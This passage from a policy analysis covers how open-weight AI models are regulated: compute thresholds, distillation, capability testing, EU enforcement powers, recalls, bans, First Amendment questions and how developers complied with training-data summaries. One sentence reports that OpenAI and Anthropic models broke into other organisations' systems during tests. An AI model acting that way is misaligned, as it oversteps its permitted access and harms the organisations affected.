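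Regnier also said that many models were probably already above the threshold. That would be a reason to raise it, to spare older or ordinary models that happened to use a lot of compute, while the efficiency of models like DeepSeek's would be a reason to lower it.

Distillation creates a second gap. The EU does not count the compute used to train the parent model, and the laws of California and New York do not mention distillation. An earlier version of New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, but the amended law dropped the definition. Keeping it would have let regulators address a capable small model without lowering the threshold for everyone, though a developer that secretly collected answers from a competitor's model would be unlikely to report doing so.

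A developer can also improve a model after its main training with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues warn that if most progress came from this later training, compute would stop being useful as an early warning. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a more recent example, if Moonshot kept the base of Kimi K3 and more than doubled its hacking score. The EU's method partly allows for this, because it adds later training by the same developer to the model's original compute total, but a small addition can still bring a large gain in ability.

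### Computation at the time of use

Users can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. None of the rules counts this extra computation, as *Beyond Training* points out. In its hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. That model would be below even the EU's threshold.

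Adding this computation to the training total would not solve the problem. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A very long attempt of a million tokens would take 2 × 10^17 operations, and a thousand such attempts would take 2 × 10^20. That is 1/50,000 of the EU's threshold, so the extra attempts would barely change the total even if they made the model much more dangerous.

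*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms instead:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of compute contributes to performance. If they were equal, a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use would make up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute, as in the example from *Beyond Training*. The paper describes the measure as imperfect.

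It is particularly hard to apply to open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can limit how long the model works on each request, but a developer that publishes weights cannot know whether a user will make one attempt or ten thousand. Regulators could calculate the score from a generous standard amount of computation, but they might as well give the model that amount and test what it can do.

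### Raising or updating the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they worry that regulators could not assess many more. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007, for dates up to August 2026. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have safety duties.

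By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not promised to do so. The study for the Joint Research Centre gives only its authors' views, so it does not commit the Commission to an update either.

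A higher threshold would affect open models more than closed ones. If the Chinese model were no longer presumed to have systemic risk, its developer would no longer have the safety duties and, if the release met the other conditions, would also qualify for the open-source exemption. The developer would then need only a copyright policy and a training summary, while the developer of a closed model trained with the same compute would still need technical documentation. The Commission could still designate the Chinese model individually, but perhaps only after the weights were public.

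Another option is a threshold that rises as the industry's training runs grow, for example one tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the threshold would equal the compute of the largest run about a year and a half earlier. They recommend reviewing thresholds twice a year and setting them high enough to allow for compute doubling between reviews.

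A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable but make the law harder to predict. Training can take several months, so a developer would need to know the future threshold before starting. A more serious problem is that a model could drop out of the top 20 because other developers had trained larger ones, yet still have a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen.

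Whether to raise the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises with them. If a rule is meant mainly to prevent misuse of published weights, there is more reason to keep the threshold fixed, or even lower it as training becomes more efficient. This does not apply where defences have improved or equally capable models are already public, because one more release may then add little danger.

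### Testing ability directly

A capability test can catch models that a compute threshold misses because they were trained efficiently, learned from a stronger model or improved greatly after a little fine-tuning. The US government has chosen this approach for its review, with classified tests of hacking ability. If officials applied these tests to open models, they could find that the hypothetical Chinese model was more dangerous than the American one, even though it was trained with a quarter of the compute.

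The main difficulty is that a model cannot be tested before it exists, so a developer may spend a great deal on training before it learns which duties apply. Classified tests add to the uncertainty because the developer cannot run them itself. Public tests are more predictable, but developers can prepare for them, which may be why open models do better on public tests than on private ones.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also from the Joint Research Centre, includes a proposal to combine many benchmarks using principal components analysis, which looks for patterns in how models' scores vary together. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming and science questions, one or a few numbers can summarise most of the differences between models. Regulators could then decide which values count as high-impact. This would be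 harder to manipulate than a single test, since a developer would have to raise its scores on many tasks.

A general score can still miss a specialised danger. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the leading closed models in hacking than in general ability. A general measure would suit the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, but regulators would also need separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious risks.

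Benchmarks also go out of date as models reach the highest possible scores. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, gives this as one reason to keep compute as the threshold measure for now. It also notes that companies must already track compute to work out the energy consumption they report under the Act. But it calls for a capability-based alternative too, which could help companies whose models used a lot of compute without becoming especially capable. That seems fair if independent testers, rather than the companies, choose the tests.

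Open weights have an advantage here because, once they are public, any competent laboratory can test exactly the model that others are using, with safeguards removed and as many attempts as its budget allows. Such tests could expose a developer that had understated its model's abilities before release. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar check on compute, in which regulators would investigate models that perform unusually well for the amount reported. This would also flag efficient or distilled models, but regulators would have good reason to examine those anyway.

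### Revenue, public services and nationality

A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies from expensive duties. California's legislators raised the threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million after opponents objected to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but the amended law uses California's revenue test instead.

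The old New York test, based on compute spending, was better suited to open-weight developers than a revenue test. A company can raise billions from investors, train a very powerful model and give it away while earning little, so it would count as a small business under a revenue test. Compute spending better reflects both the scale of the training and the developer's ability to pay for safety work. Revenue is easier to verify from accounts, but the test uses the previous calendar year's figure, so a fast-growing company can release a powerful model before the fuller duties apply. Both states count affiliates' revenue, which at least prevents a large company from avoiding the test by using a small subsidiary.

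Revenue and compute spending are reasonable ways to decide which developers must publish a long safety framework every year. But neither measures how dangerous a model is, so low revenue or spending is a poor reason to skip testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

China's test is whether someone offers a service to the public, whatever the model's size. It would therefore cover a public app built on the university model, which is below every safety threshold elsewhere. The test works well for illegal content and consumer protection because the company running the service can change it, but it does little about a criminal who uses the weights privately.

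According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the Joint Research Centre has published a related proposal to treat a model's reach (how many people use it) as a sign of systemic risk. Reach makes sense for risks such as manipulation, which grow with the number of people affected. It could be misleading for weapons, since a few users would be enough to cause a disaster. It would also undercount people who run open models on their own machines.

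A developer's nationality is usually easy to establish, and it is relevant to worries about backdoors and foreign influence. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. If the invented start-up used American servers, it might have had to guarantee weights it could not fully inspect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, so a rule based on nationality would affect much of the open-model market. It would not cover the American model, which criminals could misuse just as easily.

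### Combining compute with a test

For open weights, it is better to use compute to decide which models to test, then set duties according to the results. The EU could keep its threshold at 10^25 FLOP but at first require only notification and a short set of independent tests, run with the model's safeguards removed and with ample inference compute. The full safety duties would apply only if the model showed dangerous abilities or was among the most advanced. This would address much of the concern about regulators' capacity without leaving out models like the hypothetical Chinese one.

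The EU already has part of such a system, since providers can argue that a model above the threshold does not have high-impact capabilities, but all their duties continue while the Commission considers their case. A faster procedure would help developers of ordinary models, provided they waited for the test results before publishing the weights. Regulators would also need a way to cover smaller models, for example by requiring developers to notify them if they distilled a model from one above the threshold and spent more than a set amount doing so. Without a spending minimum, the rule could cover thousands of harmless student projects.

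Testing would still cost money, and some regulators lack the staff to do it well. Compute alone would be the better choice if the tests were easy to manipulate or delayed most releases by months. Compute would be harder to justify as a first step if independent testers repeatedly found open models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matched the leading ones at hacking or biology. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold or choose models for testing in some other way.

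## Can rules be enforced once weights are published?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone may have a copy. The publisher may be in another country, have too little money to pay a fine, or have used a false name. Authorities can punish a developer they can find, which may make it more careful next time, but they cannot undo the publication. Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for this problem. Some existing powers are still useful, especially against companies that penalties would hurt.

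### The EU's powers applied to a downloadable model

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate the model, and require the provider to act, in the extreme case by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. For any company with turnover below €500 million, which probably includes most open-weight start-ups, the maximum is €15 million.

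The Commission can request information from providers, but foreign providers of exempt open models do not need a representative in the EU. It may therefore have to write directly to a company in Beijing, for example, that has little reason to reply. The Commission can fine a company for not answering, but it would struggle to collect the money if the company had no assets in Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative, so the Commission at least has a contact for the most powerful models.

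Regulators can evaluate open-weight models more easily than closed ones. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait. Evaluators can start work on an open-weight model the day it is released, although they still need the developer's cooperation to learn about its training data and internal tests.

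The European Commission has also opened a channel for companies to report the provider of a general-purpose model they build on, and another for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels may matter more for open models, because a company that builds on the weights may notice a fault that the developer never sees.

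### What a recall could achieve

If the Commission ordered a Chinese developer to recall a very powerful model that it had published without assessing the risks, the developer could delete its download page, switch off its own hosted version, warn users and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. If it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, it could not withdraw the right to use those copies either.

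A recall order would apply to the model's provider. It would not obviously bind a website that hosts a copy or a German company that uses the model in an app, since neither is the provider. Many of them would probably act on it anyway, because a large hosting site has its own relationship with European regulators and few businesses would want to build a product on a recalled model. A recall would therefore reduce ordinary commercial use much more than criminal use. It could prevent a lot of harm from a fault repeated in thousands of products, but could do very little to stop one person from using the model to make a weapon.

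Binding commitments could be more useful for open weights. If a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. An open-weight developer could promise, for example, to withhold its next model until independent testers had evaluated it. Developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, so discussions about commitments could begin before there are any weights to publish.

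### The AI Office's staff and first cases

The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, but the AI Omnibus gave the office more work, including supervising some AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

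In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews also reported that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

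The European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Both companies sell access to closed models. An open-weight developer may also have received a request, but no publicly reported case involves one.

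The investigations could still affect open models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the two incidents because it exempts research, and both happened during testing. If the EU's courts accepted a broad version of that argument, the Commission might have little power over a model until it reached the market. The Commission could still demand changes to a closed model at that point, but it would be too late to prevent the release of an open-weight one.

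The speed of enforcement also matters, because people can make a great many copies of a model before regulators impose a penalty. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Meta may be an early test because it plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and, as of May, was the most prominent provider that had not signed the EU's code of practice.

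### Hosting sites, cloud companies and customers

When authorities cannot reach a developer, they can turn to the companies that distribute, run or use its model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

Cloud companies can do more to enforce rules than download sites can. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model or refuse an upload, as California will require for some unlabelled image generators, but it cannot see what people do with the files afterwards. A cloud company that runs the model for customers can screen requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running.

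The size of the model also affects what these companies can control. Someone with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three days and keep it on a single large hard drive, but would probably have to rent the dozens of chips needed to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters would download in about an hour and a half and run on a single chip. Rules for cloud companies could restrict use of the largest open models, at least until smaller ones caught up. Such rules could also push customers who chose open weights for privacy to run models on their own machines.

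Business users are easier to regulate because they have addresses, contracts and reputations. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to consider their legal obligations, risk tolerance and ability to manage a model when choosing between running it themselves and using a hosting provider. It adds that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight from proprietary models. A bank that uses an open model to assess loans therefore already has to follow the ordinary rules on lending. These duties can prevent careless use, but the companies most likely to commit crimes are less likely to follow them.

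Governments have the most direct control over their own purchases. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, who opposes a ban on Chinese models, notes that the US government can decline to buy particular AI products without barring private companies from using the weights. The Centre for Future Generations wants European governments to use procurement to support European open-weight developers. A government can apply purchasing rules without finding the developer or proving that a model is dangerous, though suppliers may struggle to trace a model's origins.

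### What a ban would look like

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would actually look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on which activity the government bans:

| Banned activity | Who would have to comply | What would probably continue |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Domestic developers, and foreign ones with business in the country | Releases by other foreign developers |
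| Hosting the weights or running the model for customers | Download sites and cloud companies | Private copies, foreign sites and direct file sharing |
| Using the model in products | Businesses | Private use and use abroad |
| Possessing a copy | Everyone | Secret use, unless police searched private computers |

Schnapper-Casteras asks whether a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. The Senate's defence bill raises the same problem with models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones.

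MacCarthy, who wants to ban only models that fail a safety assessment, thinks the difficulty of enforcement is overstated. He argues that people raised the same objection to gun control, and that governments still ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. He expects a ban enforced through hosting sites and cloud companies to drive dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them.

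MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful without being perfect. It would probably reduce casual misuse, since many people would not bother to search for an illegal copy. But his comparison with guns has limits, because a gun costs money to make and nobody can copy one in a few hours. A ban would also do least to stop skilled and determined criminals, who are most able to use a model in a serious attack. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach people and servers abroad.

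Such a ban would also affect people in countries that had not agreed to it. Hugging Face is an American company, so an order to remove a model could cut users in Brazil or France off from their usual source. They could set up their own sites, but the order would give them another reason to distrust American infrastructure.

A law can also ban publication indirectly. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to The Next Web. A developer that had published its weights could not comply unless the duty covered only copies under its control, as the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 eventually did.

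### Whether the US Constitution protects weights

An American ban would also have to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or a paper describing the method. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that a district court ruled for Bernstein and an appeals court agreed, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post the code. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other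 courts have often cited it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to regulators. The court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order did not target its message. So even if courts decide that weights are speech, the government could still defend a rule about what they can do.

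Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from source code, which programmers read and write to explain ideas to each other. Even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers, and weights mainly control what a machine does. He also rejects the idea that weights are speech because people can learn from them. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

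Paradis takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a body of speech, which people selected to make the model describe the world in a particular way. The Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Paradis adds that a digital image is also a list of unreadable numbers until a program decodes it. He argues that laws on the creation or spread of language models must pass strict scrutiny, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He notes that national security laws have sometimes passed this test.

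Paradis answers the point about readability well, but an image file decodes into a picture that somebody chose, while a language model can produce answers its developers never imagined. The abilities that worry regulators most, such as breaking into computers, also have little to do with any viewpoint a model conveys. A rule limited to models found in testing to have those abilities would probably be easier to defend than a ban on all open weights.

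Users may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban could violate the First Amendment if it stopped people from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game could. In 2024 he thought this rarely mattered, because most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. His point is weaker now, since nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited by Schnapper-Casteras, used open-weight models in their products. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases its case for protecting AI outputs partly on the public's right to receive information, and people who run models at home could make a similar argument.

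Requiring permission before publishing is also a problem because American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open releases as an administrative prior restraint.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because a single adverse ruling could invalidate a regime that assumes weights have no protection.

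In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof. A licensing agency for weights that followed this model would have a short deadline for its tests and would have to persuade a judge before it could block a release for long. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has some of these features, such as time limits and an expedited hearing. The main difficulty is the deadline, because if the agency ran out of time and the developer published, a later court ruling could not bring the weights back.

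### The case for acting before release

Supporters of regulation can avoid many of these difficulties by focusing on the period before publication. The few companies that can train the most capable models have offices, investors and large computing bills. Checking these companies before release is much easier than policing everyone who downloads their models.

Governments often have leverage over foreign developers too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how some Chinese developers release free weights and sell services around them. A government could require companies to submit their open models for testing before release as a condition of selling hosting or cloud services in its market. MacCarthy points out that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass an assessment before they offer a model to the public there. Testing also has support within the industry.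 *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting to ban open weights and favours mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The approach depends on how much a developer values the foreign market. A Chinese company with few European customers could ignore the Commission and publish its weights, and nobody could collect the fine. Beijing could stop the release, and its draft export controls would give it a legal means, but it might use them for different reasons. MacCarthy therefore proposes narrow cooperation between the United States and China on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He notes that the two countries' police already work together against online scam centres.

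Early checks will also become harder as training gets cheaper. A regulator can supervise a handful of developers, but probably not several hundred capable of building equally dangerous models. If a major Chinese developer delayed or changed a release because a foreign regulator asked it to, that would be evidence that this approach can work. If such developers keep publishing models above the EU's threshold without notifying the Commission and face no consequences, the EU's safety duties will in practice bind only companies that choose to comply.

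## How developers have responded to the rules

The EU offers the best evidence of how developers respond to rules on open models, because its duties have applied since August 2025 and one of them results in public documents that can be counted. It is much harder to tell whether a law made a company withhold a model or choose a different licence, since companies also make these decisions for commercial reasons.

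### Training-data summaries

Providers of general-purpose models released in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of the training content, even if their models qualify for the open-source exemption. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four: for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria 3.2. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

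The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has published two later counts, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Chinese developers with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | Not counted | None |
| August | 39 | 20 | MiniMax |
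| Early December | 80 | 46 | MiniMax, DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance |

This increase is the strongest sign that the law has changed what developers do. The duty stayed the same throughout 2026, but from 2 August the European Commission could fine companies that ignored it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted companies that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions. A business motive is unlikely to explain the increase, because a summary brings a company few customers and may help copyright owners sue it.

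The figures probably overstate the change, because developers released many new models during the year and the researchers got better at finding the documents. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, including several for old Phi models that did not need one until August 2027.

The laboratory grades each summary on transparency and usefulness, using 242 checks. Open-weight developers appear at both ends of the scale. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and Apertus got an A and an A+. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Most summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, with a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The method marks summaries down for leaving optional fields blank, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law.

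Small and open-source developers were the first to comply. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) described all four early publishers as small, open-source or both. In March, an AI Office official called some smaller providers forthcoming and larger ones hesitant (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). This suggests that a small team can manage the work, but the early publishers may also have had less to disclose or defend. Bria, for example, reported using only licensed data, and the official template requires relatively little detail about such data.

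Many of the later summaries give copyright owners little useful information. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. A newspaper therefore could not check whether a model's training data included its articles.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

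The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). Meta had already announced that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). An early version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. By September 2026, the list had lost eight names, none of them a well-known model developer, and gained one.

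*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies as signatories, including several that publish weights, such as Mistral, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

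A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has about 190 signatories, including Meta. Signing it does not commit a company to anything in the code for general-purpose models. According to Zhang Ying, the main Chinese model developers did not sign the labelling code either.

Signing the Code has been a poor guide to whether a company publishes training summaries. Meta has published them for three of its Muse models and xAI for two Grok models. By contrast, all 46 models on the laboratory's December list of missing summaries come from signatories. They include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and IBM's Granite 4.1. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had earlier criticised three signatories for releasing new models without the summary.

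The list of missing summaries probably reflects where the researchers looked, since their first search prioritized well-known signatories. Neither this list nor the list of published summaries includes any Qwen, Kimi or GLM models, so the lists are not evidence that signatories comply less often than other companies. Some of the 46 models may also share a summary with a closely related model.

Until August 2026, the AI Office gave signatories of the Code some leniency, treating those that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. But the Code offers less to developers of exempt open models, because its transparency chapter mainly covers documentation they do not have to write, and its safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Hugging Face and the Swiss developers of Apertus were not on the list of signatories in September, yet they were among the first to publish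 their summaries.

### Models withheld from Europe

The best-known case of a developer withholding an open model is Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU. These models work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open source AI models won't launch in the EU*. According to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear whether the company meant the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest platforms) or another law.

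Privacy law is the most likely reason. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that EU data regulators had questioned whether Meta could lawfully train models on posts from its social networks. Fudzilla adds that regulators had ordered Meta in June to pause training on EU users' data, and names the General Data Protection Regulation, not the AI Act, as the problem. In July, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although the model's training compute was almost four times the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. Meta would probably have withheld that model too if its main worry had been the Act's safety duties.

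Meta planned to offer the multimodal models in the UK, whose privacy law is similar to the EU's, so the text of the privacy rules was not the whole problem. This does not settle whether the obstacle was EU privacy law or the AI Act, because the UK's data regulator may have been easier to deal with and the UK has no equivalent of the Act.

Meta later moved away from open releases with Muse Spark, which it launched as a closed model. EU law was probably not the main cause, because Meta kept the weights private in every country, including those with no special rules for AI developers. Being able to charge for access and keep competitors from copying the model would be reason enough. Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 suggests that the change was not permanent.

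The retirement of two old image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, is more direct evidence of the AI Act's influence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes the owner's announcement, which says the company wanted to tidy up its range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The company might have retired such old models anyway.

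Italy banned DeepSeek in January 2025 over data protection, after regulators found the company's answers to their questions inadequate. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that South Korea raised similar concerns but worked with the company, which resumed its service there within ten weeks. These measures affected DeepSeek's own service, not the published weights, though Italy's is sometimes mistaken for a ban on an open model.

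Several developers have also delayed publishing weights for reasons that had little to do with any country's law. OpenAI and Z.ai both held back open models in every region to do more safety work. Meta is still the clearest example of a major developer withholding open models from one region.

### Licence choices

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave developers a reason to use plain Apache 2.0 or MIT terms, which clearly meet the exemption's licensing condition. But many had already chosen these licences. DeepSeek published R1 under MIT in January 2025, and Alibaba was already using Apache 2.0 for Qwen models. These licences also appeal to developers because business customers know them and can adopt a model without negotiating.

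Inkling, the first open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, shows why a permissive licence is weak evidence of the law's influence. Thinking Machines released it under Apache 2.0. According to Willison, in *Inkling*, the model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token and learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The usual formula gives:

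6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Inkling's estimated training compute is just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the estimate is right, the model cannot qualify for the open-source exemption under any licence, so the exemption would not explain why Thinking Machines chose Apache 2.0. The licence also did not lead to fuller disclosure. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the training-data documentation.

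For smaller developers, the more common problem is having no clear licence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Stalnaker and others that found only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in a form that software could read. Some of the others may have stated their terms elsewhere, but a model with no licence at all cannot meet the exemption's conditions. A developer can add a licence in minutes, although *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a position paper on academic publishing, points out that computer scientists often find correct licensing difficult.

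### European companies and Chinese models

European companies were turning to Chinese open models by the summer of 2026. Zhang Ying links this to the American export restriction on two Anthropic models in June. She cites Financial Times reporting that the restriction made a deep impression on European companies, even though the US government soon withdrew it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, wrote in August that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe, but warned that Europe could not rely on them.

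Price is an equally good explanation. Floxy, an Estonian company, reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, so it may have switched long before the American restriction. Such savings may also be overstated, because the reports come from individual companies that were pleased with the change, and a lower bill for running a model may leave out the cost of moving to it, testing it and correcting its mistakes.

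Usage figures do not settle the question, because the OpenRouter ranking, which Chinese models dominated in August, covers customers worldwide and misses companies that run models on their own servers. A better test would compare European use of Chinese and American open models before and after 12 June. If companies mainly feared losing access, use of both should have risen, because the US government cannot switch off a downloaded American model either. If only the Chinese models gained users, price or quality would be the more likely reason.

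American companies have responded to possible restrictions mostly by lobbying. Besides the large companies that signed July's joint letter, nearly 200 start-ups opposed broad limits on Chinese open models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). They argued that losing access to cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the big closed-model companies. Their opposition shows how much they value the models, but not how they would adapt to a ban.

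### What compliance asks of small developers

A small developer with an exempt general-purpose model must prepare two main documents for the EU, a copyright policy and the training summary. In the summary's six-page template, the developer identifies itself and describes the kinds of data it used and where they came from, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. It also explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The European Commission requires the summary to be ready when the model reaches the EU market. The developer must post it on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model, and update it after certain further training.

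Summarizing the training data might take a few days for a team that kept good records and used well-known datasets, but a team that scraped the web without keeping records could have to reconstruct months of work. Reliable figures on the cost to small open-source developers are lacking. The quality of the early summaries can't be used to estimate it, because teams that found the task too difficult would not have published one.

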